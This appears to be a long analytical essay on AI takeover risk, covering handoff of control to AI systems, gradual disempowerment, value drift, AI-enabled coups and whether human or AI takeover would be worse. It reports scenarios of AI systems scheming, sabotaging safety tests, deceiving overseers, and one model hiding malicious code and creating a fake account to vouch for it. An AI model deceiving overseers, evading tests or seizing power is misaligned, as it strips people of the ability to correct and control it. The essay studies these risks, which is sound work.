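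In *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a forum post from November 2025, Michael Dickens rejects the approach without going into such details. Companies plan to use a technique that nobody has ever used on a problem of unknown difficulty that they don't expect to solve themselves. Dickens thinks this is enough to show that the plan is bad. It is certainly a reason not to choose the plan if something better is available. During a long pause, human researchers would also face a problem of unknown difficulty, but they could stop or change course whenever the work went badly. Greenblatt would also prefer more time, and he and Dickens disagree mainly about what developers should prepare for if they don't get it.

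### When there is a solution but no time

The plan can fail even if alignment is fairly easy and the AI systems in charge have excellent intentions. Suppose that aligning the next generation takes ten years of consecutive research at human speed. Systems that think 50 times as fast would need about ten weeks. If those systems, or a rival's, build the next generation in four weeks, it will arrive about six weeks before anyone knows how to align it.

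Faster systems don't necessarily help, because they speed up both alignment and capability research. If everything goes twice as fast, alignment takes five weeks, but the next generation arrives in two. The systems have to change the ratio, either by moving effort from capability to alignment or by delaying the next generation. Greenblatt relies heavily on delay. His systems could gain time by negotiating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them, or lobbying for laws, and each month gained could go towards alignment.

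People may not let the AI systems use the time that way. Greenblatt warns that a company might dismiss its systems' advice to slow down as a bias towards safety, or order them to go nearly as fast as possible. Its leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of a takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Corrigibility keeps a system from seizing power, but it also means the system could only warn the leaders that this was reckless, and would then have to obey them.

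An honest system might also tell employees that their company has been reckless. Greenblatt thinks this could tempt companies to train the honesty out, or to avoid building systems with such good judgement. Companies that did either would lose much of what makes deference worth the risk.

### Whether AI systems in charge would slow down

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, the August 2026 post that expects AI systems in charge to slow progress, assumes that people both trust the systems and have handed decisions over to them. The systems would limit themselves to a few urgent goals, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence and preventing coups. They would leave larger projects, like settling space, until they understood human values better. The author also allows that things might instead go "wildly, wildly faster".

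How believable the claim is depends on who has handed control to AI systems. If one company has, its systems can directly slow only that company, which probably put them in charge because a rival was close. A government's systems could restrain every company in the country but not those abroad. The claim is most believable for a coalition of governments, whose systems could slow nearly everyone. But governments able to agree on a joint handover would already have overcome much of the distrust that makes slowing down difficult.

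For a single company, the claim therefore depends on how well its systems negotiate. They may find a bargain that people missed, such as a shared schedule for training runs or a division of the profits, and they could work through thousands of versions of a treaty in a day. But the other side also has to believe that the systems will keep their promises.

Redwood Research hopes that rivals could inspect the systems' code, but nobody, including the models themselves, can yet understand a trained model by reading it. A rival could still run a copy of the system in thousands of situations and see what it does, which nobody can do with a human diplomat. But this would require a company to give away its most valuable secret. The rival would also have to confirm that the copy matched the system in charge, and a scheming model might recognise the tests.

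However, an agreement may not require anyone to read a model's mind. States have verified arms treaties by counting missiles, and AI systems could agree to let inspectors measure how much computing power each side uses for training. Such an agreement can hold even between parties that don't trust each other. People could negotiate it too, but AI systems would do so faster and perhaps design better inspections. This advantage is smaller than the one they would have if their minds could be read, but it doesn't depend on a breakthrough in interpretability.

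### Handing decisions back

The handoff post also gives four reasons why AI systems in charge might return control to people. They could decide that the handover had been a mistake, for example because too few people had agreed to it. They could finish their urgent tasks, or find that further progress required more intelligence than they could make safe. Or they could discover that they were misaligned but still be honest enough to say so and step down.

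The fourth reason applies to a misaligned system only if the system cares about giving up power even when its other goals give it the most reason to keep that power. Developers could train specifically for this, and a system with minor faults might well give up power, but a schemer would not. The other three reasons apply to systems that are already well aligned, so they do more to limit how long a good handover lasts than to rescue people from a bad one.

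Even AI systems that were willing to return control to people might not do so under time pressure. Greenblatt wants the systems to keep checking whether deference is going well and to bring people back if that would be better. But if the systems are better than people at managing the danger, and nobody can slow down, he thinks they should keep trying to fix the problem themselves, even when things are going wrong. By that reasoning, people would seldom get control back before the emergency was over or somebody had managed to pause it.

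People must also still be able to take control. The post concludes that nobody should dismantle human institutions during the handover. A reader replied that this is too weak, because institutions can remain in place while the people in them forget how to do the work. After the handover, people would mostly answer the systems' questions and review their proposals. Reviewing a plan gives people practice in judging someone else's solution, but not in thinking of the options, choosing under pressure or carrying out the decision.

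The reader added that people delegate the most demanding decisions first, and they learned to judge by making those decisions. They may go on writing competent-sounding reviews long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. If the systems perform well, nothing reveals the lost skill, and paying people to practise looks like a waste.

How serious this is depends on how long the AI systems are in charge. In a handover lasting six months, experienced officials and researchers would forget very little. But systems working at 50 times human speed would do 25 years of work in that time, so the people taking over from them would face laboratories, treaties and weapons they had never learned to manage. Over ten years, human skills would also be lost, as people retired and their replacements had never made a major decision without AI.

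Practice could slow the second kind of loss. A government could have a human team make some real decisions from start to finish without AI advice, and accept that these would sometimes be slower or worse. The decisions would have to be important enough for the team to learn from, but not so important that a mistake would be disastrous. Practice would do much less about the first kind, since people can't keep up with 25 years of change in six months however well they train. Slowing that loss would require the AI systems to work more slowly or keep what they build simple enough for people to run.

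## Whether human values still matter after control has passed

Redwood Research's plan leaves some people with the right to overrule the AI systems in charge. If those people nearly always agree with the systems, as in AI 2027's second ending, what they want may no longer matter much. What people want may matter even less if AI replaces them in one role after another without a planned handover, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

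### The child king and his vizier

Kokotajlo compares a country that has handed its decisions to AI with a kingdom whose child king trusts a Grand Vizier to run things. The king's word is still law, but according to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind. If so, it hardly matters whether the king is kind or cruel, or how well he gets on with neighbouring kings.

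The slowdown ending, the second ending of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, shows how a country could get there. This time the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that connects half a million copies of Agent-4, and its researchers question isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, which gives the researchers enough evidence to shut the model down.

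They replace it with Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English. It still has the wrong goals, but people can read its thoughts and would catch it plotting. By comparing those thoughts with the Spec, they find a training method that works and build Safer-2, which has the right goals. Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's reasoning, which people can't, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. By April 2028 the human researchers can no longer keep up, and AI systems have written most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe. It obeys the committee, as the Spec requires, but the committee no longer raises objections.

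We can use Kokotajlo's comparison to decide whom to study when making a prediction, but that doesn't quite settle whose values matter. Suppose the vizier knows that the king hates war and would forbid any invasion, so he never proposes one and the king never has to veto it. We could correctly predict peace by studying the vizier. But the kingdom is at peace because of what the king wants, and under a warlike king the same vizier would plan invasions.

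### Systems that obey and systems that judge for themselves

How much people's values matter depends on why the AI system acts as it does. An obedient system tries to do what the people above it want, even in matters they never look at, so if a cruel committee oversaw it, the results would be cruel. A system that acts on its own view of what is good would do much the same under any committee, and people's values would affect it mainly through its training.

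Many systems would be somewhere in between. Kokotajlo describes a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board and would leave if dismissed, but has a different philosophy and takes more risks. The board could trust this person completely and still regret the choice, because the organisation would change direction wherever the board gave no instructions.

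There could be many such gaps. If an AI system makes 10,000 important decisions a month and a committee examines 20, the committee can get its way on all 20 and still leave 99.8% of the decisions to the system. The committee's values affect the remaining decisions only if the system tries to decide as the committee would have.

Safer-4 is also a mixture. It accurately reports its secret talks with the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, to the White House. But it also tells DeepCent-2 that its own American masters are not yet ambitious enough, and that it will one day help them fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. It then secures most of the resources in space for that purpose. The committee doesn't seem to have asked for this, although Safer-4's loyalty to one country presumably came from the people who trained and instructed it.

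The two meanings of humanity's alignment also have to be kept apart here.

| | How good people's values are | How well people act together |
|---|---|---|
| The systems obey people | Matters a great deal, above all for those who can give orders | Matters whenever several people or countries give orders |
| The systems act on their own view of the good | Matters mostly before and during training | Matters mostly for how carefully the handover happens |

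Obedient AI systems can make people's values matter more than they do today, because the systems carry out orders so effectively. A few people with bad aims could use such systems to rule everyone else.

### What people would still decide

People choose which AI systems to put in charge, train them and write their instructions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which AI systems trained in the 1960s learned moral defects that many people at the time did not recognize. If those systems had then taken charge and protected their goals, people's later moral progress might have had very little effect.

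In the slowdown ending, the whole Oversight Committee must approve any change to the Spec. Its members are five to ten company executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. In March 2028 they discuss with Safer-3 whether the Spec could give everyone's interests equal weight, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. They mostly avoid answering. Four months later, Safer-4 is dividing up space on behalf of Americans and their allies.

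A corrigible system also keeps taking orders. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out three strategies towards China: hold back, race for dominance, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and avoids the risk of war. The President chooses to race, and both countries spend months building robots and weapons before they make a deal anyway. Safer-3 is the better strategist, but the President's desire to win determines how much danger everyone faces. Later, both presidential candidates get similar help from AI because enough committee members vote for a fair election. Different members might have voted to help only one candidate.

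Even an AI system that acts on its own view of the good must learn about people by studying them, if that view includes their welfare. What it learns will depend on the evidence it uses. A system that studied what people watch late at night would form a different idea of a good life from one that asked them the next morning what they were glad to have watched. If people are spiteful or confused, the evidence will reflect that. If the systems ever hand decisions back, people will make them with whatever values they have by then.

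In AI 2027, people's ability to act together seems to matter less after the handover. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats fail to agree on a slowdown. Their engineers think they could verify one, but neither government wants to be seen giving in. The following July, the AIs Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 quickly reach an agreement, although they don't trust each other at all. They will jointly design a new AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only that AI.

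But distrust between people has already affected who takes part in those talks. In June, the Americans warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and say they could prove it with access to its weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They have older models run American-designed tests instead, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged them. It then bargains for its own share of space and is willing to betray the Chinese population. If the two governments had trusted each other more, they might have discovered that it was misaligned.

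The AI Futures Project says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and critics think it needs a great deal of luck. In the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise that people use the time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would require far more cooperation from people than the slowdown ending does, but they would be cooperating while they could still decide what gets built.

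### Ants and the limits of human concepts

An obedient AI can give people what they want only as far as they can say what that is. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligence might serve us. He assumes the ants have succeeded in aligning the humans, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans to see whether the ants would have got what they wanted.

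In the first case, the humans do only tasks that make sense to an ant. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but nobody studies disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start to die. In the second case, the humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

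Other memoirs describe attempts to limit the humans' help. In the fifth, the humans understand that a fungus is killing the ants but may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to develop a drug, and many colonies collapse.

In the seventh, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what the ants would want, because they would have to be very different from ants to understand the choice. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, the result would reflect the Council's opinions more than the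 ants' wishes.

This blurs the line between a system that obeys and one that acts on its own view. The further an obedient system's options go beyond what people can understand, the more it has to guess, and the more its way of guessing decides the outcome. Conitzer thinks a lot then depends on whether moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, is true. If it is, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding those facts, and our limited concepts would be less of a problem. He adds that we might not like what it found, such as that humanity should gradually die out and make room for a society of lizards. If there are no such facts, the system has no independent standard for correcting its guesses.

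People have language and can learn, so the comparison with ants fits a system that has gone through a foom much better than one that hasn't. Conitzer accepts that if AI ended up only somewhat cleverer than us, we could still usefully take part in its decisions with a lot of effort and help, though he sees little reason to expect AI to stop there. While the systems in charge stay near the human level, people can probably express most of their wishes to them. But those systems would be no better able than people to write instructions for a superintelligence, because they can't see the world as it would either.

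### How people could lose control without handing it over

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which control passes to AI systems without anyone deciding to hand it over. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people. People have some explicit influence, through voting, strikes and boycotts. Much of their influence is implicit, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. We rarely notice the implicit influence because it has always been there.

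Workers in the United States have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. You can buy a coffee because other people earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and because you have earned money yourself.

Control starts to pass to AI when AI does the work better or more cheaply. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more. Firms that insist on understanding their AI lose business to firms that don't, even if the people running both would prefer to be careful.

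Wages then make up less of the economy, and people's spending guides less of what it produces. People don't necessarily become poorer. Suppose they keep producing and consuming 100 units a year, while an AI economy starts at 10 units and doubles every year. People's share of the total falls to 24% after five years and about 1% after ten. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

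Governments have educated their people and given them rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxes and willing soldiers. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits could do the same, and automated police would not refuse its orders the way human police sometimes do.

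The governments of the richer oil states can keep citizens comfortable without giving them much say. This is a better warning than the one in *Position* (2026), which claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia. The paper argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The money would help, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments depend even more on the state continuing to treat them well.

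Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates, ideas could spread because they suit AI systems, regardless of how they affect people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the erratic Bing persona. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies can adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting.

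*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people would not notice such a change, because culture forms the preferences they would judge it by. This goes a little too far, since plenty of people regret what social media has done to their own habits. But it's harder to organise against a change that many people have come to like.

Each of these changes makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. Competition undermines good intentions here too, so people's ability to act together matters most.

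People might still be able to regain control after losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People who keep formal authority can still meet this definition. The MIRI essay explains why regaining control would be hard. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and would save only 100 without it, removing the AI looks like killing 100 people a week.

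People also find it hard to agree to switch off anything they rely on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the government instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

The earlier sum for R, the total risk of a takeover, has no term for this process. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people permanently lose control this way if no takeover happens first. With the same invented numbers, the total rises from 0.26 to 0.33 with people in charge, and from 0.19 to 0.27 with the more trustworthy AI systems in charge. Putting AI systems in charge might also change the 10%. They could restrain the competition that drives the process, or complete it by taking over the last jobs that still required people.

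### Whether capable AI would help people keep control

Critics find the steps from useful AI to powerless humans vague. They say inequality might well grow without humanity as a whole losing control. AI systems could be better than people at managing complexity and helping rivals cooperate. They could also forecast where a policy would lead, so people would see the danger in time. If a few factors decide whether things go well, critics argue, supporters should be able to name and measure them.

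Kulveit and colleagues do suggest things to measure, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of new laws. But they don't say what levels would put people's influence in serious danger, so the critics are partly right.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes an earlier stage that researchers could examine now. Before AI replaces workers outright, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift from those values while people are still doing it.

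Software has outperformed people for decades without taking power from its owners. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the main counterargument. A navigation program finds routes better than the driver does, but the driver picks the destination and can tell whether the car has arrived. If an AI system chooses a company's strategy, the owners may have no similar way to check its work. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra's comparison to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it. He has no adult he can trust, and every applicant can seem reasonable in an interview.

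Whether AI would help people cooperate depends partly on whom it advises. Suppose that ten firms could each gain 3 units by replacing their staff, but each replacement costs all ten firms 1 unit because customers have less to spend. A firm that replaces its staff is 2 units better off whatever the others do, but if all ten do it, each loses 7 units (3 − 10 = −7). An honest AI adviser would predict this loss and still have to tell its firm that replacing staff pays. The ten advisers could prevent the loss if they could draft an agreement that bound all the firms.

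Supporters of the argument reply that people may ignore such advice or be unable to act on it together. That seems plausible because in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies publicly agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing but signed only a voluntary accord.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pauses of 2026 show that developers can interrupt it, at least for a few weeks. But a pause in training doesn't stop companies from replacing people with the models they already have.

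### Slow drift in AI values

Barnett, who expects AI systems to gain power gradually, has described how this gradual shift could end badly even with nearly perfect alignment and no deception. In his scenario, AI and robots go from producing about 10% of the economy's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their work is no longer worth much, but they keep their titles while AI runs everything. At first almost all the systems are content to work for people, though their values differ slightly from what people would want. The systems' values then drift under pressure from their environment and their own culture, until they decide to stop listening to people. Because AI speeds up change, this might take years or decades instead of centuries.

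Barnett did not put the chance of this above 50%, mainly because people could ask honest AI systems to predict the drift and suggest remedies. But there might be no remedy, or one that only a superintelligence could find.

Whether a system that cared about people would keep its own values from drifting also depends on what kind of system it is. A system that aims to do what a certain group of people would want after careful thought has a reason to look for changes in its own motives, because those people would want it to. A system that merely has values similar to people's has no such outside standard, so after a small change it would judge by its changed values and see nothing to repair.

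A simple model shows how much correcting drift matters. Suppose a system's values move one unit each year in a random direction. After 100 years, they are typically about 10 units from where they began. If the system halves that distance each year before the next move, the distance typically stays at about 1.2 units, however long the system runs. If competition instead pushes the values one unit in the same direction every year, the distance reaches 100 units after 100 years without correction, but levels off at 2 units with it.

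Barnett points out that people have never managed to stop their own values from drifting, and that many don't want to, because some of the change comes from moral reflection. He adds that new AI systems are cheap to create, and whoever creates one bears little of the long-term harm if its values are slightly wrong. But developers can test and reset AI systems in ways that nobody could or should use on people. An AI society could probably afford to monitor its members' values, although fierce competition might lead some of them to spend less on it.

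The correction in the model also requires a fixed reference point, which for an obedient system is what people want. If people's tastes and opinions come mostly from AI by then, the system can stay within two units of those tastes and opinions while both move far from anything people would choose today.

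## A person who takes power with AI compared with an AI that takes power

An AI system whose values never drift from what its user wants could still help that user take over the world. The earlier cases were mostly about how likely a takeover is, but a dictator with loyal AI systems and an AI that answers to nobody could produce very different futures. Measures that make one of these takeovers less likely can make the other more likely, so it matters which would be worse.

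### How AI could free a ruler from needing other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, argues that AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that put his orders first. The head of an AI company could secretly have its systems make their successors loyal to him, and armies and ministries might later rely on those successors. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power.

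A coup can become possible even if nobody was planning one when these systems arrived. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a country buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. The robots will then obey some illegal orders, and a leader who never intended to seize power may realize that he could use them to do it.

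After taking power, the ruler could replace even his closest allies, whose support dictators have always needed, with AI systems. These systems could also keep pursuing his goals indefinitely.

Forethought thinks that countermeasures could make this risk very low, though they take time. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the same capabilities. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, another rough Forethought note, gives one contributor's guesses at the risk of a coup in the United States if that country comes to dominate the world through AI: 22% if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 10% if in 2035, and 7% if in 2045.

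A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. If the AI systems that carry it out are only pretending to be loyal, the new ruler will stay in power only until they no longer need him. A commenter in the discussion *AI-enabled coups* thinks anyone attempting such a coup would make things very easy for misaligned systems, because he would have to trust them and could not easily use other people to control them. The same commenter finds some hope in the case where the coup succeeds, because if the systems seize a country and hand it to the person who gave the order, alignment seems to be working.

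### The average person and the average AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Forethought marks the note as rough. Davidson first compares a random person with a typical future AI, and then compares the kind of person who would actually seize power with the kind of AI that would. His conclusion is about the second comparison, but most of his evidence is about the first.

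People fall far short of their own moral standards, and Davidson thinks this is because selfishness has often been rewarded. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it. Selfishness still often benefits people within their lifetimes, because nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all day. Developers can monitor a model in training much more closely, and much of that training rewards it for honesty and kindness. Davidson finds current models nicer, more patient and more selfless than people.

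*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, posted in January 2025, argues that developers only reward AI systems for "being" nice and helpful. The updated note from May 2025 changes "being" to "appearing". This is more accurate, since a judge can reward only what it notices, but it weakens the argument.

A commenter on the original post collected several experiments in which older language models played economic games, with mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and people about 37%. In a game about donating to strangers, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate reliably, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up giving nothing. The commenter pointed out that the models had no use for the money, so they gave up nothing they valued by being generous.

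Davidson himself acknowledges that future systems may be less kind, mainly because a growing share of their training consists of tasks that a program sets and scores, such as writing software or doing AI research. This favours drives like making progress every minute, using resources well and disliking running out of time. An AI with such drives might use the future for things that people would find almost worthless. He still expects it to care somewhat about people, because it would also have had some training in being helpful and honest. He suggests strengthening that training by placing a coding system in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and having developers sometimes score how it treats them.

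By 2026, this concession looked more important than it had at first. Ryan Greenblatt told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that at least some models learn a general tendency to seek high scores, not just the particular tricks that training rewarded. He recalled a security test in which a model offered a public software project a useful fix with malicious code hidden in it. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the first. Few people would call this behavior honest, though it wasn't cruel.

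### Allowing for the fact that somebody took over

Most people never try to seize a country, and most AI systems may never try either. The people and AI systems that do try differ from the rest, so comparing them could give a completely different result from comparing a typical person with a typical AI system.

Davidson first considers a simple argument that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but much less about the values of future AI systems. Even if AI values are better than people's on average, the worst of them could be far worse than the worst human values. The argument holds if only systems with very bad values seize power.

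He then argues that values alone don't decide who seizes power. An AI with excellent aims might take over because it expects to achieve more of them that way. A system refrains mainly because it is willing to accept correction and respects laws and other people's freedom. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that training failed to instill these traits, but only moderate evidence that the AI's aims are bad.

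A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 90% of the AI systems developers might build have good aims and 10% have bad ones, and half of those with bad aims would take over if they could. If 1% of the systems with good aims would also take over, about 15% of the systems that take over would have good aims. If 20% of them would, because they are confident that they know best, that share would be about 78%.

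The 90% is harder to defend than Davidson suggests. Replying to the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, evhub thought the argument holds only if alignment is easy, because when it is hard, a system is both more likely to take over and more likely to do something terrible afterwards. He expected training that rewards results to make alignment harder. The same company also carries out both of Davidson's parts of training with the same methods, so a failure in one should lower our confidence in the other.

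As with Agent-3, good behaviour may not show whether a model is aligned or only pretending to be. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes one reason a model might pretend, which is that while people are in control, it can earn the most reward by looking safe at all times. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Patel in another interview that even people's words don't always reflect what determines their choices.

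One of Davidson's readers compared Claude to an actor playing a nice character. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. This is a fair answer for the situations researchers have tested, but they haven't tested how a model behaves when it rules the world. They could try to convince a model that it had taken over and see whether it stayed kind. The result would be informative if the model was convinced, but the models capable of a real takeover are the most likely to recognize the test.

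The behaviour of current models is some evidence that developers can teach a system good aims. It is weaker evidence about a later system trained differently, and weaker still once that system has ignored the people it was supposed to obey.

Selection also affects which people seize power. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others and a lack of empathy. If one person in 50 is ruthless, and ruthless people are 50 times as likely to seize power when they get the chance, about half of those who seize it are ruthless. Most people never get the chance, and the careers that lead to it may already favour ruthless people, which would raise that share.

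Davidson also gives a reason for hope. Ruthless people often harm others to get something, and a ruler with secure power and enormous wealth has less to gain from doing so. But a secure ruler also has less reason to be kind. Many conquerors treated some people well because they needed their help, and a ruler with an AI workforce would not need human help.

### What a human ruler would still want

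Even a ruthless person has a body, enjoys company and understands friendship. Several of Davidson's critics think this would make a human takeover better than an AI takeover, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. One argued that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people. A tyrant who wants others to love or fear him needs them to exist.

Another commenter replied that no ruler has ever had the power to replace everyone, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. A future ruler could also find AI companions funnier, more attractive and more loyal than human ones. The critic answered that a dictatorship with living subjects can still improve one day, whereas extinction is final. That difference is important, but less so if AI systems can keep the ruler alive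 or enforce his wishes forever.

Davidson doubts that the aims of an AI in power would be as strange as the critics assume. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both learn, so an AI would probably care about things we can recognise. The critics pointed to networks that learned goals their trainers never intended. One was supposed to identify tumours in medical images and instead learned to identify the rulers beside them. Davidson's defenders can say that a ruler is still a human concept, but a goal such as making paperclips can be easy to understand and still be worthless.

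Human rulers may also be worse because some people want others to suffer. Davidson mentions sadism and revenge, which developers try not to reward in AI systems. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus is more worried about fanatics who believe that wrongdoers deserve extreme punishment and that most people are wrongdoers. Such a ruler would regard the punishment as a duty, so he would have no reason to relent once his power was secure. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them all, but it would have no reason to torture them.

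Davidson also regards competence as "a very big deal". A ruler of the world would face unfamiliar dangers, such as threats from other powerful minds or a discovery that makes destruction easy, and an AI clever enough to seize power would be less likely than a human to make a disastrous mistake. But, as he says in his summary, a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who takes over the world with AI will have excellent advice, so competence favours the AI only if human rulers tend to ignore that advice, as proud and suspicious people might well do.

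Some readers accepted most of Davidson's points but reached the opposite conclusion. One said the arguments left them thinking a human takeover would be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. Davidson assigns no probabilities to the main steps, so it is hard to tell exactly where he and this reader disagree. They may disagree about how much good training still affects an AI that has broken its most important rule.

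### Carlsmith's doubt about trusting other people's values

The critics assume that people's values are close enough to one another. Carlsmith questions this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), starting from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. On that view, a powerful system that leaves out just one part of what we value could ruin everything. If it left out our dislike of boredom, for example, it might fill the universe with a single perfect experience, repeated forever.

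Two goals can agree in all ordinary cases and still differ over the best possible arrangement of the universe. Someone who searches hard enough for that arrangement will find where they differ. Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply to AI systems but not to people. Classical utilitarians, for example, want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure diseases and give to charity, but if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with happiness and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

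Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless artificial bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value if they ran the universe.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient reply that people would come to agree if they thought carefully for long enough. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflecting on its goals could leave it with almost any goals. Human reflection seems to have the same problem. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with power, or even our own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change what we want.

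Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and expects a great many people to do much better than a paperclip maximiser. In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes the attitude behind such arguments as a basic distrust of the universe, which people often acquire from a personal tragedy or from seeing how brutal nature is. If so, evidence about AI may not change that attitude much.

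Carlsmith's question narrows the gap between human and AI rulers in Davidson's comparison, whether value is fragile or not. If value is that fragile, nearly every human ruler would waste the future, just as an AI would. If it is sturdier, a typical human ruler might do reasonably well, but so might an AI whose training gave it roughly human values. Anyone who expects a large gap has to show that people's values differ much less from one another than from those of AI systems. People's similar bodies and upbringing make this plausible, but nobody has measured whether it holds for people who could have anything they wanted.

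Carlsmith concludes that the danger comes largely from anyone having unlimited power. People have never fully agreed on what is good, and they live together partly because nobody can impose their answer on everyone else. Having several AI systems instead of one doesn't remove the danger if they are all indifferent to people and far stronger than them. Those who care about good outcomes need enough power to protect themselves but don't need to rule everyone else.

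A reader added that sharing the world with others who have different values isn't always a loss. Population growth adds people who don't share our values and reduces each person's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison works best when the newcomers are roughly our equals and don't band together against us. Neither a ruler with an army of loyal AI systems nor a superintelligence would be roughly our equal.

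Boaz Barak takes a similar view in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He considers both rule by AI and rule by a small unelected group bad futures, even if everyone is well off. He also opposes safety measures that would give more control to a supposedly good AI.

### Obedient systems and systems that can refuse

Some protections against one kind of takeover make the other more likely, so developers can't simply prevent both at once. Greenblatt described the problem to Patel as a spectrum. An AI at one end works like a loyal lawyer and pursues its user's interests within fixed limits. An AI at the other end is more like a decent human contractor, who does the job but may report something terrible or refuse to take part in it.

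If every official and soldier were an AI of the first kind, nobody would be left to delay a government's malicious plans, resign over them or tell the press. Greenblatt doubts that our society could cope without this protection, particularly since some ways of gaining power are harmful but legal.

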